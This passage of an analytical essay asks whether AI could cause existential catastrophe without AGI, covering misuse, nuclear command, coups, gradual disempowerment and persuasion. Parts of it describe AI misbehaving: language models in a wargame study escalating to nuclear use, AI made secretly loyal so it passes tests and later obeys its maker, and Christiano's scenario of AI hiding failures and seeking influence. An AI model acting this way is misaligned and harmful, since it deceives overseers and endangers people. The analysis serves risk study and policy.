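Suppose each of the last four steps stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. Only one attempt in 10,000 would then be existential. This number is invented and may be far too high or too low, but it illustrates why existential misuse should be much rarer than catastrophic misuse, which might need only the first two steps and part of the third. With 1,000 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one succeeding would be nearly 10 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because after the first catastrophe governments would presumably work very hard to prevent another.

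| Danger | Does it spread by itself? | What an attacker needs outside the computer | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapon | No | Materials, equipment and a way to release it | Controls on materials, protective equipment, evacuation |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, if it is contagious | A laboratory, skilled work and testing | Early detection, isolation, vaccines and treatments |
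| Hacking | Yes, between vulnerable computers | Often only an internet connection | Updates, backups, disconnection, manual controls |

A chemical weapon has almost no chance of causing an existential catastrophe by itself, because it doesn't spread from person to person. To harm ten times as many people, an attacker would need to make and release roughly ten times as much. That involves more suppliers, more accomplices and more chances to get caught. Narrow AI that suggested better poisons would not change this.

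Hacking has few physical bottlenecks, which is one reason attacks increased so quickly in 2026. Most of the harm it does is indirect. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC thinks AI malware is likely to hit Britain's infrastructure by 2028. A long power cut in winter could kill a lot of people, and simultaneous attacks on power, water and hospitals could be catastrophic. But engineers could disconnect the affected machines, run some equipment by hand and rebuild the rest. Most attackers also don't want to destroy civilisation, and the NCSC expects AI to make them faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Extortionists, for example, need victims who can pay. Hacking could become an existential threat mainly by setting off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

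Biology is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because a contagious pathogen could spread around the world after a single release, and the people who released it might be unable to stop it. A combination of engineered pathogens was one of the routes to extinction that the RAND researchers could not rule out. But an attacker who wanted to kill the last isolated survivors would probably have to live through the first outbreak.

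Very few people want everyone to die, including their friends and themselves, but this gives only weak protection if the technology spreads widely enough. An attacker who only wanted to kill many people might misjudge how contagious a pathogen was. Narrow AI might make such mistakes more likely if it helped people create organisms that nobody understood well.

Misuse could also be existential without killing most people if it gave somebody permanent power, as in the modified paperclip example. But that person would have to govern billions of unwilling people indefinitely, and a better poison or virus would not be enough.

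Premise 1 therefore looks solid for chemical weapons, fairly solid for hacking, and only probable for biology. No narrow system is known to be able to design a pathogen that could end humanity, but it would be rash to assume that none ever will be able to.

### Would AGI make these dangers worse?

Advocates of a ban can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that AGI would make the same dangers much worse. In Aguirre's chemical weapon example, an obedient AI replaces a team of chemists, any of whom might have refused or gone to the police. Unlike the drug software, an AGI could plan the work, notice mistakes and explain how to correct them.

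An AGI could also make narrow systems more dangerous. It might use a genome model more skilfully than most biologists, combine it with other design programs and learn from each failed experiment. If so, not building AGI would reduce the risk from narrow biological tools, even if the tools themselves didn't change.

The number of people who could attempt an attack also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen and that one person in a million would want to use those skills for mass murder. On average, the skilled group would include 0.01 such people. If AGI gave the skills to 10 million people, it would include 10. Many of those 10 might never get access to a laboratory, but a lack of expertise now keeps most would-be mass murderers from trying, and AGI could remove much of that barrier.

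AGI would not remove the need for materials, equipment and time. A more intelligent AI does not make cells grow faster, and suppliers can refuse a suspicious order from an AGI as easily as one from a person. An AGI might get around some of these obstacles by paying people or operating an automated laboratory. So the extra danger depends partly on how well governments and companies control the physical side of the work, and they could improve those controls whether or not anyone builds AGI.

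AGI could also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do or designing a vaccine within days of an outbreak. But a factory would still have to make the vaccine and people would have to receive it, while a contagious virus would keep spreading by itself. Once a biological attack has begun, these physical delays may therefore slow the defence more than the attack. Good narrow tools could also design vaccines, as Aguirre argues, so AGI may add less to defence than it first appears.

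How much AGI would add to the danger from hacking depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If GPT-6 Astra is already AGI, as Greg Brockman has suggested it might be, then its break-ins to the simulated network are evidence of what AGI adds. If it isn't, then general-purpose AI short of AGI can already carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network, and much of the danger has arrived before AGI. Much of the danger in biology could also arrive before AGI. If the general-purpose models allowed under an AGI ban kept improving, the ban would protect people from misuse less and less, unless governments also limited what those models could do or who could use them.

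## War, weapons and the concentration of power without AGI

Governments have armies, police forces and, in nine cases, nuclear weapons. A narrow AI that made any of these more effective could do a lot more harm in a government's hands than in a criminal's, even if the AI had no aims of its own. One speculative attempt to map the dangers of this kind of AI ended with four questions:

- What would make a worldwide totalitarian state more likely?
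- What would make war between great powers more likely?
- What would make misuse of AI more common or more harmful?
- What could go wrong for AIs, or digital copies of people, whose welfare matters morally?

The last question may have little to do with a world without AGI. A working digital copy of a very capable person could do whatever that person could, so it would be close to an AGI, and a ban might well cover it. Simpler AIs might also be able to suffer, but nobody knows how to tell. Misuse by small groups is mainly a danger in biology and hacking. War and totalitarianism differ because the people using the AI may already control a country. Both risks test premise 1, that AI causes existential catastrophe only through AGI, and premise 4, that people can govern the risks of what they build instead.

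### Finding submarines and missile launchers

Nuclear deterrence works when each side holds back from striking first because it expects enough of the other's weapons to survive and hit back. Submarines and mobile launchers matter because they are hard to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and might also locate every mobile launcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could quickly destroy the command systems a government needs to order retaliation.

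Narrow AI could do these things. Finding a submarine means picking out a faint pattern in a lot of sensor data, which is the sort of task narrow AI does well. An AGI might invent better sensors sooner, but people can invent them too.

Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one at the start of a war. If those chances are independent, the enemy has a one in 160,000 chance of sinking all four. If better tracking raises the chance for each submarine to 80 per cent, the chance of sinking all four rises to 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a force that seemed completely safe could become unreliable without any change to the submarines.

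The government might respond by building more weapons, letting more officers order a launch, or planning to fire as soon as it receives a warning. In a crisis, it might strike first because it feared losing its weapons if it waited. Its enemy could foresee this and would then have more reason to strike first too. All of this could happen even if the tracking didn't work, as long as the government believed it might.

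New weapons can both lower and raise the risk of war. Russia's Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could stay in the air for a long time. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) suggests that it could make war less likely by preserving Russia's ability to retaliate. But if Russia launched it early to protect it, other countries might think an attack was coming. The paper also reports that experts do not expect Russia to lose its ability to retaliate any time soon, despite American missile defences. AI might cause countries to lose confidence in their ability to retaliate, but there is little sign that this has happened yet.

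### Short warnings and false alarms

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Leaders may have only minutes to decide what to do. AI could give them more time by recognising an attack sooner. But if leaders feared that enemy drones or hackers could cut them off from their forces, they might feel they had to decide even faster.

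Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is one in a million. Suppose also that a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 per cent.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer today might find it harder to overrule an AI that had been right about everything else for years, especially if nobody could explain how it reached its conclusion. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could lead a person with the final say over a launch to act on a machine's mistake.

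Automating part of the nuclear launch process doesn't require advanced AI. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

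Governments may also be tempted to automate because a threat is more believable if no person can back out of it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO against certain kinds of military action to help Estonia. Each participant was randomly shown a vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat, or a nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. The explicit threats were more credible and effective than the vague ones. All three surveys gave at least some evidence that automation made a threat even more credible or effective, although the results were inconsistent. Automation also made the public, but not the politicians, more worried about an accidental launch. Survey answers are weak evidence of what politicians would do in a real crisis,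 but they suggest that a reckless government could see an advantage in giving up control.

General-purpose AI may create its own dangers if leaders rely on it for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

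| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, while both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents. None of the models made a concession, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. It used them in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

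Nothing real was at stake in the games, and no people played them for comparison, so the study can't show that human leaders would have been more careful. All three models are also out of date. But the study is a good reason not to assume that an AI adviser will be cautious. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring whether AI could help people make decisions in a crisis.

Even a small increase in the yearly risk of nuclear war would add up. To use invented figures again, if the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within 50 years would be about 39 per cent. If AI raised the yearly risk to 1.2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. A nuclear war that AI helped cause would clearly refute premise 4, but it would refute premise 1 only if humanity never recovered.

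### What the nuclear states have promised

In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that people would keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy of keeping people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. A promise that covers only the decision would still allow an AI to produce a false alarm that leads to it.

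The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that cites both statements, demands human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communication. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, 118 countries voted for it, 9 against, and 44 abstained. None of the nuclear states supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

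Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions, which would exclude a drone that chooses a single target. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

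On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February without a replacement. It adds that governments readily reject letting an AI launch weapons by itself but have not formally committed to forgo it.

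Perry World House is still fairly hopeful about agreements on AI because armies take years to adopt new technology, so rules that governments agree on now might go out of date more slowly than the models do. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards. One might be a rule that no government acts on an AI's warning until a separate system without AI has confirmed it. A ban on AGI would not create these rules or safeguards.

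### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without human involvement after someone switches it on. Some have been in service for decades. The Phalanx gun on many warships can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves for the last part of an attack if jamming cuts off the operator, although a person has usually picked the target. These are all narrow systems, so a ban on AGI would not cover them.

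A government with enough drones could kill a great many people. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If one in ten killed somebody, they would kill 450,000 people. At that rate, killing 100 million people, the threshold Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use for a catastrophe, would take a billion drones. A large industrial country might eventually be able to make that many, but its enemies would have time to notice and build defences. Like poison gas, drones do not spread by themselves, so they are very unlikely to cause human extinction.

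Many countries want rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2024 a UN committee passed a resolution on them by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports. The resolution led to further talks, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind countries as a treaty would.

The small number of people needed to use autonomous weapons may matter more than the number those weapons could kill. In 1994 the organisers of the Rwandan genocide had at least half a million people killed in about 100 days, largely with machetes, clubs and guns. To do this, they needed a huge number of ordinary people to take part. A government that had enough autonomous weapons could attempt something similar with the help of a few technicians.

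### Ruling with fewer people

A dictator needs many people to watch the population, arrest opponents and sometimes shoot protesters. These people can refuse, leak plans or change sides. Narrow AI could reduce a dictator's need for them.

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. People had to listen to the recordings and read the files. AI can transcribe calls, recognise faces and search messages for signs of dissent, so a much smaller staff could watch everyone all the time.

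Automated policing would link surveillance to punishment. If a camera recognised someone at a banned meeting, a program could freeze their bank account and stop them from buying a train ticket before any officer looked at the case. The program would need only a list of rules and access to the right databases, not an understanding of politics.

But knowing about dissent isn't enough to stop it. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, yet when around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. A ruler who can't count on soldiers to fire on a crowd often has to give way. With armed robots or drones, a ruler would depend less on soldiers' willingness to fire, and this may be the most important change.

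The need for accomplices protects against seizures of power, and the protection grows with the number needed. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal would expose it. If the refusals are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6 per cent. If the plot needed only five engineers, the chance would be 77 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since people are braver when others refuse too, but that also makes a large group harder to rely on than a small one.

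### Which coups would need AGI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to them. People who build AI could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it passes every test and then helps them once the army has adopted it. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at skills such as hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

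The report is mainly about AI that outperforms top human experts in the areas that matter most for seizing power. Such an AI might not be an AGI, since it could be poor at medicine or physics. The table below shows which versions of each route would probably need something close to AGI and which might not. These classifications are inferences and do not come from the report.

| Route | Might work without AGI | Probably needs AGI or something close |
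|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI replaces people | Drones that guard key buildings and break up protests | AI that runs the whole army and civil service |
| Secret loyalty | A hidden command that makes military drones obey somebody else | AI that plots for its maker and judges when to act |
| Exclusive access | Hacking that shuts down communications or exposes opponents' secrets | AI that plans the entire takeover and invents decisive new weapons |

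The hidden command is the most worrying of the versions that might work without AGI. It could be quite simple, and a few people could insert it. If an army bought all its drones from one company, a single hidden command might give somebody control of all of them. Using several independent suppliers and carefully inspecting the software would each make this much harder. In a country that still relied on human soldiers, the plotters would also need to defeat or persuade them, and armed drones alone might not be enough to do that.

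Advocates of a ban can reply that AGI would make all three routes much easier. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that not building AGI or superintelligence is the most important step against concentrated power, because they could replace whole groups of people. The power those people had would go to the company or government that controlled the AIs, or to the AIs themselves if nobody controlled them.

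The economic part of this reply is particularly strong. Even a dictator with a robot army needs people to grow food, run factories and pay taxes, so a general strike can still do a lot of damage. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much physical work, but human skills became more valuable because there was other work that only people could do. Horses had no other useful skills, and they lost nearly all their economic value. Rulers with narrow AI would still need people for some work, whereas AGI could make people as unnecessary to the economy as horses became.

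Aguirre accepts that power could become too concentrated even without AGI. He doubts that making models public would help much, since a few companies dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and public funds that hold shares in AI companies. These measures could work in a democracy that wanted them, but they would do little in a country whose ruler already had surveillance systems and drones.

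### How long a tyranny could last

A dictatorship that lasts 50 years is a disaster, but only a permanent one could be an existential catastrophe. Critics of the "don't build AGI" argument can say that even a permanent dictatorship might be possible with AI weaker than AGI, because a regime only has to notice and crush each threat before it grows, and that doesn't require brilliance.

Narrow AI could help regimes last much longer. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years. If surveillance and automated force cut that yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have an even chance of surviving for nearly 700 years, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. To make tyranny permanent, AI would have to keep the risk of collapse close to zero indefinitely.

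Revolt is only one way regimes fall. Dictators die, and their followers fight over who comes next. A regime that doesn't rule the whole world also has foreign rivals, which may defeat it in war or grow richer than it. Surveillance could help a ruler spot a disloyal general, but it wouldn't ensure a competent successor or keep the economy growing. An AGI that carried out a dead ruler's wishes, ran the economy and held off every rival could remove most of these weaknesses.

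People who cannot threaten a ruler may still change their mind. Much moral progress has come from elites who acted on conscience or public pressure, as when Britain gave up the slave trade at considerable cost. However, British campaigners could publish pamphlets and petition Parliament. A regime that read every message could stop a similar movement before most people had heard of it.

A permanent world tyranny without AGI therefore seems possible but unlikely, mainly because it would first have to conquer or outlast every other country. A long-lived national tyranny is much more plausible, and it could still defeat the argument because a regime that nobody could remove could decide to build AGI in secret. There might be nobody left in the country to report it.

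## Slow and cumulative harm from many limited systems

The catastrophes considered so far each have an obvious cause, such as an AI escaping, somebody releasing a virus or a government starting a war. AI might also do great harm without any such event, if thousands of ordinary systems each made society a little more fragile or people a little less necessary. Most of those systems would be legal and useful, and a ban on AGI would allow nearly all of them. If this harm could become existential, premise 1, that AI causes existential catastrophe only by way of AGI, would be false even if no single limited system were very dangerous.

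### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) disputes the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until something triggers an irreversible collapse. The trigger may be modest, such as a cyberattack that the same society would have survived ten years earlier.

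Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, perhaps with a faulty AI model, and spreads to whatever depends on it. It grows as it spreads, either because other systems build on the error or because its effects feed back to its source and make it worse. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She expects partial recoveries along the way, so the decline would zigzag.

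Harms that look minor could add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, and five separate problems each double that chance. Together, the five problems raise the yearly risk to 3.2 per cent and the 20-year risk from 2 per cent to 48 per cent. Solving any two of them would cut the 20-year risk to about 15 per cent, so people could be much safer without solving all five.

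### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, simple trading programs helped cause a crash in American share prices that was mostly over within half an hour. The two US financial regulators later reconstructed the sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment firm started selling futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion. Its program tried to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
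2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then sold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
3. Other traders passed the fall on to individual shares. Many automated systems stopped trading because prices had moved so far, which left very few buyers. Some shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent.
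4. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when it reopened, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices.

The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, before recovering to close about 3 per cent down. A British trader later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel, though experts disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

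The crash fits the first three stages of Kasirzadeh's mechanism well. None of the programs was anywhere near AGI. Each followed fairly sensible rules, and the trouble came from how those rules interacted.

People could reverse the crash because the programs obeyed the pause and human traders had their own idea of what the companies were worth. The exchanges could also cancel more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades. No one can cancel a power cut or a missile launch in the same way, so a similar chain reaction among programs that control physical equipment could do lasting damage. However, regulators responded to the crash by adding automatic pauses for individual shares. Small disasters can make a system either more or less resilient, and the accumulative hypothesis holds only if the damage outpaces the repairs.

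### Kasirzadeh's world of 2040

Kasirzadeh's example scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has proved inadequate because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it.

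Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets that were already unstable collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust their governments or one another, which slows repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they were not built for. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

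The table below is a rough judgement of which steps need AGI. Kasirzadeh doesn't classify the steps this way, but she says her argument also holds for narrower AI with extreme abilities in particular areas.

| Step | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|
| Fake videos and propaganda ruin public debate | No |
| Constant surveillance makes people censor themselves | No |
| Laboratories with little expertise make new pathogens | Possibly, because narrow models mostly help experts |
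| Automation removes 40 per cent of jobs, and AI maintains and improves itself | Probably something close to it |
| A cyberattack blacks out three continents | Probably not, since general-purpose models can already hack well |
| Civilisation never recovers | Unclear |

Most of the steps could therefore happen without AGI, but the last one, a permanent collapse, is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that during COVID-19 an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The survivors of a worse disaster would still have books, tools and farmland, and they could rebuild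 without the AI systems that had failed.

Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that may not be existential. This version is much easier to defend. It counts against premise 4, that people can govern the risks of what they build instead of AGI, but not against premise 1.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Existential catastrophe could also happen slowly without a collapse. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and taxpayers, so they have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

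As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits loses little if its citizens stop working, so it has less incentive to represent them. The losses can also reinforce one another. People with less money have less influence over laws, including laws about AI. If AI also produces most of what they read and watch, they may find it harder to organise, or may come to think that handing over more decisions is natural. They could end up living comfortably but with no say in anything important.

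Solving the alignment problem would not necessarily help, because a company's AI could do exactly what the company wants even if the company no longer benefits anyone but itself. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state to oil-rich countries whose governments have less reason to look after their citizens because most of their income comes from oil, not from their citizens' labour. The paper says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. But Saudis have very little say in how they are governed, so the comparison illustrates disempowerment better than poverty. Norway also has a lot of oil but is still a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. The same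 reasoning supports the paper's proposal to tax AI now, while governments still need their citizens.

### How much work AI would have to replace

People could keep a lot of influence even if AI did most of the work. A government that got half its revenue from AI companies and half from people's wages and spending would lose up to half its income if it let the population fall into poverty. If AI companies supplied 95 per cent of its revenue, it would lose at most 5 per cent.

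Some jobs give people more power than others. If AI did 90 per cent of the work in a country but people still ran the ports and power stations, those workers could shut the country down by striking. But they might use that power only for themselves, and everyone else would then have to rely on votes, savings or goodwill.

It would be hard to replace nearly all workers with narrow systems. Most jobs consist of many different tasks, and when a machine takes over one, people usually move to others. To keep up with them, AI would have to learn new jobs about as quickly as people do. A single system or a network of agents that could do this would come close to the definition of AGI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as one in which AI becomes more capable than human experts across many connected domains. An effective ban on AGI would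 therefore probably prevent complete economic disempowerment.

General-purpose AI below AGI could still cause part of this harm. An AI that did most office work about as well as an average employee would not be a full AGI under Aguirre's definition, but it could put a large part of the middle class out of work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after the technology exists, through policies on how society uses AI and how people meet their needs.

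People without jobs could live on shares in AI companies, and AI advisers might invest for them as skilfully as for anyone else. This would help, but many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and the law often bars ordinary people from investing in them. Owning assets is also less secure than being able to earn a wage, because people who can't earn may have nothing left if they lose their assets.

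### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, described another gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train an AI to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Christiano worries that AI will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

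Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce complaints about the police. At first the AI might send officers where people need them, but later it might find that hiding failures and discouraging complaints works better. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but as the system became more complicated, they would need AI to find the problems too. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, particularly if they were getting richer. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

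In the second half of the post, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that is useful to them. A war or natural disaster then sets off a series of failures in automated systems, and society depends on them too much to recover. This resembles Kasirzadeh's trigger, except that the systems have goals of their own and people can't get rid of them afterwards.

Christiano's story should not be used as evidence that narrow AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Richard Ngo once read the first half that way and criticised it, arguing that an AI able to hide police failures from determined investigators would have to reason and plan about as generally as a person. In the comments on *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, Christiano answered, "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency," and confirmed that he had in mind systems with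 a detailed understanding of the world. Ngo then removed the passage from another version of his essay. Christiano also doubted that Facebook's newsfeed steers society in the relevant sense, since it doesn't choose posts in order to change politics in the long run.

The story is more relevant to general-purpose AI just short of AGI. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. Any AI could bring this about if it did most of the work in those domains well enough that people stopped learning to do it.

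### How well AI changes people's minds

Kasirzadeh thinks AI could weaken people's ability to make decisions together, as do Kulveit and colleagues. The best evidence for this so far comes from experiments on political persuasion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 19 language models tried to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had much less effect. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, one conversation moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. About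 30 per cent of the factual claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports a second set of experiments, which looked at real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video adverts in earlier elections. The model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

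These effects are large for political persuasion. None of the models was an AGI by a demanding definition, and Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training could make a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. A ban on AGI would therefore do little to prevent AI persuasion.

The effects are probably smaller outside an experiment. The researchers paid participants, whereas few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Suppose a party's chatbot reached a tenth of voters and persuaded one in 25 of them to switch from its rival. The gap between the two parties would change by 0.8 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but it would not end democracy, and the other party could use a chatbot too.

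AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who accepted a conspiracy theory believed it about 20 per cent less on average after conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant that millions of people already trust may be a more serious danger than campaign chatbots if its owner quietly adjusts it to favour one side. No experiment has measured the effect of such an adjustment over several years.

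### Whether there would be time to put things right

The obvious reason to doubt that slow harm could be existential is that people would have time to notice it and respond. For example, scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed to phase them out. Leaded petrol is a less encouraging case, since it remained on sale somewhere in the world for nearly a century. But both problems were reversible, and people eventually acted.

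Jedlička makes a similar objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. In both accounts, feedback makes matters worse but hardly ever better, and society moves towards disaster with little resistance. But technological change often provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, but thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, and a permanent loss of human influence would have to happen in all of them.

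This objection is strong, but it does not show that the outcome would be safe. Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. If countries that restrain AI fall behind, as Christiano expects, their example may not last.

The best reply is that people correct slow harms through elections, strikes, courts, journalism and expert knowledge, which AI might erode. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That is reassuring only if votes continue to control what governments do. British monarchs still approve every law, but they lost the power to refuse long ago. But that loss was not so gradual that nobody noticed, since one king was executed and another fled the country.

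One commenter asked Christiano why people could not keep working on better AI and replace the bad systems later. He replied that the problem might be too hard, or that change might become so fast that people had only a few years to act. The second reason depends heavily on AGI or something close to it. If AI advanced more slowly, people would have longer to find out what was going wrong.

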